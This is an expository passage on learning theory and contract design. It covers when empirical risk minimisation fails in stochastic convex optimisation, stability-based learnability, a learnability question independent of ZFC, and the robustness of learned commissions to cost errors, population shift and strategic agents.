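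### When the empirically best point fails

The fat-shattering dimension determines when uniform convergence holds, but not when the empirical maximiser or some other method succeeds. Stochastic convex optimisation is the standard setting for showing that these three conditions differ. The parameter is a point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Each input assigns a loss to every point. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. Lower loss is better, so the empirically best point is the one with the lowest average loss on the sample.

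Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of finding the center of a cloud of data when some coordinates are missing. One instance is a survey with d questions, of which each person answers a random half. The loss of a proposed profile is its distance from a person's answers, counting only the questions that person answered. If everyone's true answer to every question is 0, the profile of all zeros has zero loss.

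With ten people and 1,024 questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one question has no answer from anyone in the sample. A profile with a 1 on such a question and 0 elsewhere also has an average loss of 0 on the sample, but its expected loss is 1/2. The two profiles tie on the sample, so choosing the empirically best one could give either.

Adding a small term to the loss breaks the tie in favour of a bad profile. The term pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1 and adds only 0.01 to the loss of the all-zero profile. With infinitely many questions, every finite sample leaves some unanswered. The empirically best profile is then unique and has an expected loss of at least 1/2, however many people respond.

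### Stability

The problem is still learnable. Instead of minimising the average loss alone, we can minimise

average loss + (λ/2) × (distance from the origin)²

for a small λ. This is called regularisation. It works because the penalty makes the choice stable, so that replacing one input in the sample hardly moves it.

Let r be the distance between the best points before and after the replacement. Because of the penalty, the objective rises by at least λr²/2 at distance r from its minimum. The replaced input and its substitute each have weight 1/N in the average, and each one's loss differs by at most r between the two points. So λr²/2 is at most 2r/N, and r is at most 4/(λN).

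Stability matters because a sampled input and a new one come from the same distribution. On average, the sample overestimates the chosen parameter's value by as much as a sampled input's value falls when a new input replaces it and the parameter is chosen again. In the A and B example, with equal shares of the two types and 100 sampled agents, replacing one agent changes the principal's choice between α = 0 and α = 1/2 about 4% of the time. When it does, the new contract earns her 1/4 less from the replaced agent, so her forecast is about 0.01 too high on average.

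In the convex problem, the chosen parameter's loss on the sample is lower than its expected loss by at most about 4/(λN), and the penalty adds at most λ/2 to the expected loss. With λ = √(8/N), the total is about 2.8/√N. So with 3,600 samples, the expected loss is on average within 0.05 of the lowest possible, in any number of dimensions.

Uniform convergence still fails after adding the penalty, because a profile with a 1 on an unanswered question has an average loss in the survey that is 1/2 below its expected loss. The empirically best parameter therefore solves the penalised problem without uniform convergence, and without any parameter that is always best. The problem does not satisfy Vapnik's strict consistency, so that requirement excludes more than trivial cases.

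Regularisation can't work here by restricting the search to a fixed, simpler class. The profile must lie in a tiny ball around the origin if everyone's true answers are 0, but the ball needs a radius of nearly 1 if everyone's true answer is 1 on the first question and 0 on the rest.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, when values are bounded, a problem is learnable if and only if some method is both stable and nearly the best on the sample. If a method is stable, the sample average of the parameter it chooses is, on average, close to that parameter's expected value. A stable method that is nearly the best on the sample is therefore also nearly the best in the population. For the converse, any method that learns can be run on only √N of the N samples. This new method still learns, though more slowly, and it is stable because replacing one of the N samples at random usually doesn't change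 its output. On a learnable problem, the best sample average also approaches the best expected value, so the new method is nearly the best on the sample too.

This condition covers every learnable problem, but it is harder to check than a dimension because one has to find a stable method or prove that none exists.

### The price of insisting on the empirically best point

In d dimensions, enough data makes even the empirically best point reliable. Vitaly Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that the number of samples it needs must grow with d, at least like d/ε + 1/ε². (This is not the Feldman who wrote *Combinatorial Contract Design*.) Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this number is also sufficient, up to logarithms. The table ignores constants and logarithms:

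| Goal | Samples needed | With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All averages accurate | d/ε² | 4,000,000 |
| Every empirically best point nearly optimal | d/ε + 1/ε² | 200,400 |
| Some method nearly optimal | 1/ε² | 400 |

The constants are large. For the second row, the theorem of Carmon and colleagues requires about 275 million samples for a confidence of only 75%.

The saving from d/ε² to d/ε comes from the shape of the losses. Carmon and colleagues compare each loss with its tangent at the best point. The error in the tangents doesn't depend on d. The rest of the loss is its height above the tangent, which is never negative. Telling whether such a quantity averages ε or 2ε takes only about 1/ε samples. Similarly, it takes fewer flips to tell a coin that lands heads 2% of the time from one that lands heads 4% of the time than to tell 48% from 52%.

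Feldman's lower bound left open the possibility that a sensible way of breaking ties among the empirically best points would avoid the bad ones. Burla and Livni (2026) ruled this out in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every N, they construct a problem in 6N dimensions with a single empirically best point. With probability at least 1/2, this point misses the optimum by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows, as does every point whose average loss on the sample is within order N^(−3/2) of the lowest. An earlier example in which the only empirically best point was bad needed a number of dimensions exponential in N, and some points whose average loss on the sample was extremely close to the lowest were still good.

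Without uniform convergence, optimising too precisely can lead to a bad choice, whereas for contracts a smaller optimisation error ρ always improved the guarantee. Gradient descent, for example, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss. If the step size times the number of steps is about √N, and the steps are small enough, its expected loss is within order 1/√N of the best. If that product is N^(3/2), it can get so close to the lowest average loss that it fails on Burla and Livni's problem.

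A good method may not fit the sample well. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the best possible rate with one pass through the data, taking one step per input. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) describes a problem where, with probability 1/2, the point this method returns has a high average loss on the sample despite a low expected loss.

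The differences are smaller in binary classification. If some rule in the class is perfect and the VC dimension is d, the standard bound on the error rate of an empirically best rule is of order (d/N) ln(N/d), plus a confidence term. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, the logarithm is about 4.6. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) removes the logarithm by combining predictors trained on longer and longer initial parts of the sample.

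### A class that the axioms leave undecided

For some classes, the usual axioms of mathematics do not determine whether any method can learn them. *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the finite sets in the memorising class, without the constant option. A set's expected value is then the probability that a new input falls in it. The paper considers distributions with finitely many possible inputs, so the best set always has value 1. A method must find a set with nearly that value from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the distribution.

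Every finite set that contains the whole sample has a perfect average on the sample, so the difficulty is choosing among these tied sets. The sample itself is a poor choice. If a million inputs are equally likely, a sample of 100 covers at most 0.01% of the population, so the learner has to add the right points from outside the sample.

This would be easy if the inputs were whole numbers. She could take every number up to the largest in her sample, and a new draw would exceed that largest number with probability at most 1/(N + 1). This method does not work for the numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number.

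The continuum hypothesis would give her another way. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors, which can go in a numbered list. The learner takes x, the sampled number that comes last in this order, so all the other sampled numbers are on x's list. She chooses the set containing x and every number on its list up to y, the last sampled number on the list. This set is finite and contains the whole sample.

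It also depends on only two of the sampled points, x and y. If the set determined by two points misses more than 5% of the population, it contains the other N − 2 points with probability below 0.95^(N−2). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so with 300 samples the chance that any pair determines a set that contains all the other sampled points but misses more than 5% of the population is at most about 1%.

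If instead there are infinitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers, no method works. Both situations are consistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, provided those axioms are themselves consistent, so ZFC can neither prove nor refute that the class is learnable. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers to call this "independent" and to reserve "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer in finite time.

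The result shows that no dimension can characterise learnability in general if finitely many inputs and parameters are always enough to show that the dimension is at least a given size. This rules out the VC, pseudo- and fat-shattering dimensions, and any others of this kind. It does not rule out the stability condition, because that condition refers to the existence of a method.

The results for the classes in the earlier sections still hold. The fat-shattering dimension still determines whether uniform convergence holds, and uniform convergence fails for the finite sets whatever the size of the continuum. Commissions and bounded contracts remain learnable with the sample sizes already given. The method based on the continuum hypothesis is a function that nobody could program. Ben-David and colleagues trace the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a function rather than an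 algorithm. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the whole-number method would work on real data.

Later examples include some in bandit learning and in classification with many labels. One of the newest is about a learner who sees only positive examples, such as confirmed cases of a disease, and must return a rule from the class. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) construct a class with a VC dimension of only 2 for which ZFC does not settle whether a deterministic method can succeed.

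Each large set in the class consists of the same infinite set A and one extra point, its marker. When all the examples come from A, the learner can't tell which marker belongs to the true set, and a wrong one may be a common negative case. If she chooses a marker at random from a long list, she is unlikely to pick that one. Without randomness, she must vary her choice with the sample. If A is large enough, every such method has an infinite part of A on which it always picks the same marker or always returns a single point, and it fails under a suitable distribution there. The sets involved are far larger than any that data could come from. When the inputs can be put in a numbered list, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a method without randomness exists.

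## What if the sampled types are wrong or unrepresentative?

Learning a commission takes a manageable number of agents, but the guarantee assumes that the principal knows each sampled agent's exact type and that future agents come from the same population. Small violations of some of these assumptions do little harm, but small violations of others can do much more, because the contract that looks best on a sample tends to be exactly at a point where an agent is about to change his behavior.

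### What a pilot would have to measure

Dütting and colleagues motivate their samples as historical data about individual agents, but a platform's records usually show only what each creator produced at the rate the platform was paying at the time. Høgsgaard requires only the sample's average utility under any candidate contract, which is easier to provide.

A pilot can supply those averages if every participant works for a while under every candidate share. With 61 candidate shares in steps of 1/60, rounding the best share up to the next candidate loses at most 1/60. Choosing among the candidates using averages accurate to within 1/60 loses at most 2/60 more, for a total of at most 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 14,040 agents are enough for 95% confidence. This number holds even with only one random outcome per agent and share, because the principal's profit from a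 single outcome lies between 0 and 1 and its mean is the expected profit being estimated.

The pilot needs about 856,000 outcomes in total. If each agent tried only one share, it would need that many agents, and the number would grow as 1/ε³, as found earlier for outcome feedback. Reusing the same agents reduces this growth to roughly 1/ε².

This design assumes that a musician responds to a trial share as he would to a permanent one, but he probably won't build a studio because of one good month. The design also works only for short lists of contracts, and the grid for ten separate payments had 10⁶⁰ contracts.

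### A cost that is off by 0.001

Suppose every agent is of type B and succeeds half the time if he works. The principal believes that working costs him 0.25, so she offers a share of 0.5. If the true cost is 0.251, he is better off not working and she earns nothing. A share of 0.502 would get him to work and earn her 0.249.

Unless it is zero, the best commission on a sample is a critical value of some sampled agent, so it is always exposed to such errors. As with rounding, setting the commission slightly too high is safer than setting it slightly too low, and Dütting and colleagues call upward the "safe" direction.

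Errors that vary across agents can do less damage than an error shared by all of them. Suppose the true cost is 0.25 for everyone, but the estimates are spread evenly between 0.24 and 0.26. On a large sample, the best share is 0.52, which is enough to satisfy the agent with the highest estimate. Everyone then works, and the principal earns 0.24 instead of 0.25. If every estimate is instead 0.001 too low, no one works and she earns nothing.

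*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who may take any action within δ of their best utility, and assumes they choose whichever of these is worst for the principal. This model also covers misestimated costs, because if every estimated cost is within κ of the truth, the agent's real choice has an estimated utility within 2κ of the highest.

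Their remedy is to move a contract t towards the reward vector r:

t′ = (1 − √δ) t + √δ r.

This is the small profit share that protected against rounding errors. A similar argument shows that the principal loses at most 2√δ − δ.

Because of the square root, the guarantee is weak unless costs are known very precisely. With costs known to within 0.001, δ is 0.002 and the bound is 0.087. For a bound of 0.01, the principal would need to know costs to within about 1/80,000 of the largest reward. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct agents with many actions for whom no contract does much better than the bound, so a different adjustment would not help in general.

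For type B, the same formula raises the share from 0.5 to 0.522, which earns her 0.239, only 0.010 less than the most she could earn if she knew the true cost. Small errors can affect the result in fewer ways when the agent has few actions.

The argument works for each type separately, so the bound also holds on average over a population. A principal who *learns* from estimated costs should double it, because the errors may also have hidden a better contract from her. With costs accurate to 0.001, measurement error could then cost up to 0.175 on top of the sampling error. (This covers errors in costs only. Errors in the outcome probabilities would also distort her estimate of what each action earns.)

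Bacchiocchi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the best robust contract exactly for a single known agent. They also show that, under outcome feedback, approximate responses add at most 2√δ to the average regret per round.

### When the population changes

The creators a platform samples may differ from those who get the contract, for example because the contract applies a year later or because the sample consists of volunteers. The standard measure of this difference is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations D and D′ give to the same event.

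If values lie between 0 and 1, no parameter's expected value can differ by more than τ between the two populations. The expected value is the average, over thresholds y from 0 to 1, of the probability that the value is at least y, and each of those probabilities differs by at most τ. Now let p̂ be the empirical maximiser on a good sample from D, and p′ the best parameter for D′. Then

F(D′, p̂) ≥ F(D, p̂) − τ ≥ F(D, p′) − 2ε − τ ≥ F(D′, p′) − 2ε − 2τ.

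The change in population therefore adds at most 2τ to the loss, and more data from the old population doesn't reduce this extra loss. For bounded contracts, where the principal's utility ranges from −1 to 1, the extra loss is at most 4τ.

The factor of 2 is necessary in general. Suppose a fair coin changes to land heads only 40% of the time, so τ = 0.1. Someone who still bets on heads wins 40% of the time instead of the 60% available from tails, a loss of 0.2, or 2τ. The loss from a contract may be much smaller than the bound. If the share of As falls from 0.6 to 0.4, τ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4, but a principal who keeps paying nothing earns 0.20 instead of the 0.25 she could have earned.

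Total variation is a poor measure of small changes that affect everyone. If every creator's costs rise by 0.001, the new population may share no types with the old one, in which case τ is 1 and the bound is useless. The profit share from the previous calculation is the right protection in this case, because it depends on how far each type moves, not how many move.

Old data can also come from several populations. Hoeffding's inequality allows samples from different distributions as long as they are independent, and *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (2026) extends the guarantee of simultaneous accuracy at all prices to past buyers drawn from different distributions. The sample averages now estimate averages over the mixture of past populations, so τ is the distance from that mixture to the future population.

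### Agents who know what the data is for

In the A and B example, type A agents earn nothing if the principal chooses α = 0 and 0.25 each if she chooses α = 1/2. Every type A agent would therefore like her to think that type B is common. Suppose that 60 of 100 sampled agents are type A. If 11 of them pretend to be type B, the sample appears to contain only 49 type A agents, and she switches to α = 1/2. She then earns 0.25 per agent instead of 0.30.

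*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies the extreme case of a single agent who shapes everything the principal believes about him. She doesn't suspect this, and offers the contract that would be best if her beliefs were right. If she can't verify costs, he can take the entire surplus. A type B agent could claim that working costs him 0.49. She would then offer him a share of 0.98 and earn 0.01, while he would earn 0.24 because his real cost is 0.25. By claiming a cost of almost 0.50, he could take nearly all of the surplus.

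If the principal can verify costs, the agent has to incur any cost he claims. He can still hide his efficient methods, do needless work or mix several actions at random. Deng and Li prove that he can secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus. The principal's revenue can be an arbitrarily small fraction of that surplus. But if the expected rewards of the agent's productive actions differ by a factor of at most L, her share is at least of order 1/log L.

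One agent among thousands has much less influence. Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, measure this for a seller who sets the empirically best price. They ask by what fraction m false bids among N can lower the price, after the seller excludes a small fraction of the highest bids as possible prices. For buyers' values between 1 and D, the expected reduction is at most of order

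D^(8/3) m^(2/3) ln²N / N^(1/3).

This expression shrinks to zero, but very slowly. With one false bid, and leaving out D and the hidden constant, it is 1.9 at a million bids, which is uninformative because a fraction can't exceed 1. At a billion bids it is 0.43. The rate improves to m ln³N / √N if the values have a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that very high values are rare.

Deng and colleagues use these bounds to analyse a sale in two phases. The seller first runs second-price auctions with no reserve price, in which a bidder who ignores the future does best by bidding honestly. She then uses the bids to set a reserve price for later auctions. A long first phase leaves each bidder little to gain from lying, but it also delays the revenue from the reserve price. The seller can choose the length of the first phase so that both the gain from lying and the loss of revenue approach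 zero as the number of auctions grows.

The protection is weaker when many people lie, since the bound rises with m. In the A and B example, an A loses nothing by lying if the principal can't check his type, so even a tiny chance of changing the contract gives him a reason to lie. No result of this kind seems to exist yet for contracts learned from a sample of agents. A principal could remove the motive to lie by fixing the pilot participants' future terms in advance.

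When each person's data determines his own terms, a larger sample doesn't reduce his influence over them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sellers who set prices based on buyers' reported characteristics. Buyers adjust those characteristics to get lower prices, and the resulting bias remains however much data the seller collects. One remedy is to start with random prices, so that buyers have no reason to distort their characteristics.

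Agents' reports of their types can still be useful if the rules account for lying. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the principal asks strategic agents for their types over T rounds and achieves regret of order √T, the same growth rate as for commissions under full feedback.

### Checking the chosen contract on new agents

The principal can test for all of these problems at once by offering the chosen contract to some new agents and recording what she earns. She needs accuracy for only one contract, fixed before the new data arrives, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. For a commission, 600 agents give 95% confidence that her expected earnings are at most 0.05 below her average from the new agents. Testing a bounded contract takes 2,397 agents, however many outcomes it pays for, while learning one with ten outcomes took up to 492,514.

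The check also doesn't require types, only one outcome per agent, and those outcomes reflect real costs and behavior. If type B's cost is 0.251, a principal who offers 0.5 expects half her agents to succeed, but none do. Twenty agents would be enough to show that she is wrong, since the chance of 20 failures would be about one in a million if her expectation were right.

A good result shows that the contract earns what she hoped, but not that it is the best available. If she tests several contracts and keeps the one with the highest average, she is choosing from the data again and needs the union bound. The new agents must also come from the population she will face.

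Unlimited payments also make this check unreliable. In the earlier example, the contract pays 2,500 for a near miss, and 0.3% of agents always produce one. About 16% of the time, none of 600 new agents produces a near miss. The contract then appears to earn 1 per agent, although it loses more than 6 on average.

### Small samples and worst-case bounds

Sample sizes from general bounds can be far larger than the worst case requires. In *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) calculate the exact worst case for a shop that must choose its stock before it knows demand. They measure the expected extra cost as a percentage of the lowest achievable expected cost. In their main example, running short by one unit costs nine times as much as having one left over, so the stock level with the lowest average cost on past demand is the 90th percentile of that demand.

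| Largest extra cost | Samples from earlier bounds | Samples from the exact analysis | Samples for the best possible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,088 | 21 | 14 |
| 10% | 29,762 | 71 | 50 |
| 5% | over 100,000 | 210 | 161 |

The smaller numbers still hold for every distribution of demand. No distribution needs the 29,762 observations in the earlier bounds, which were large because of how they were proved. The upper bound for commissions may be too large for the same reason. The number of agents needed for a loss of 0.05 is known only to lie between about 65 and 8,584.

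Besbes and Mouchtaki also find that more data can make the empirically best choice worse. With 10 to 19 observations, the shop stocks the second-highest past demand. The worst distributions have only two levels of demand, say 0 and 1. If demand is rarely 1, a longer record is more likely to contain two such days, which leads the shop to stock a unit it will seldom sell. The worst-case extra cost works out to about 21% with 15 observations and 29% with 19. It is 26.8% with 20, when the shop switches to the third-highest demand, and 8.1% with 100. The best possible method avoids such jumps by choosing at random between two past demands that are next to each other in rank.

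*Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) starts from a known result about pricing with a single sample. If the distribution is regular, meaning that revenue is a concave function of the probability of a sale, a seller who charges exactly what one random past buyer would have paid earns at least half the best revenue on average. Her probability of a sale is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so her average revenue is the area under the revenue curve. Because the curve is concave, it lies on or above the triangle that joins its peak to the two ends of the base, and the triangle's area is half the height of the peak.

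That proof doesn't carry over to contracts, because the jumps in the principal's utility rule out this kind of concavity.

### Contracts learned in simulation

In *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks*, Wang, Dütting and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict the principal's utility from a contract's payments, then searched for the contract with the highest prediction. Each sample was a random contract together with the principal's exact expected utility from offering it to one fixed agent. The experiments therefore test learning about one agent from many contracts, while the guarantees in the earlier sections cover learning about a population from many agents.

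An ordinary ReLU network, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, represents a continuous function made of linear pieces, so it can't reproduce the jumps in the principal's utility. The best contract always lies on a boundary where the utility jumps, so a continuous network is likely to be wrong where accuracy matters most. They added a constant that can differ from one piece of the network's function to the next, so its output can jump too.

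They generated problems with 25, 50 or 100 outcomes and between 4 and 256 actions, and trained both kinds of network on 50,000 contracts. On average, the discontinuous network's contracts were 28.29% better for the principal than the ordinary network's, and 23.84% better than the best contract in the training data. The discontinuous network did best on problems where its jumps matched the real ones. With more than 1,000 outcomes, it still found contracts at least 1.7 times as good as the best in its training data.

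These results suggest that typical problems may be much easier than the worst case, in which a principal who sees only outcomes needs exponentially many rounds. But the problems were synthetic and the utilities had no noise. A real principal would have to repeat each contract many times to get data this clean.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) simulates the noisier setting with commissions. The agent is a trained program that solves mathematics problems with a smaller or a larger language model. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and ended with one close to the theoretical optimum. It averaged 143 rounds per share, whereas the union bound requires 1,347 per share to estimate every share to within 0.05. The agent's behavior was fixed during the experiment, so it could not respond strategically to what the principal was learning.
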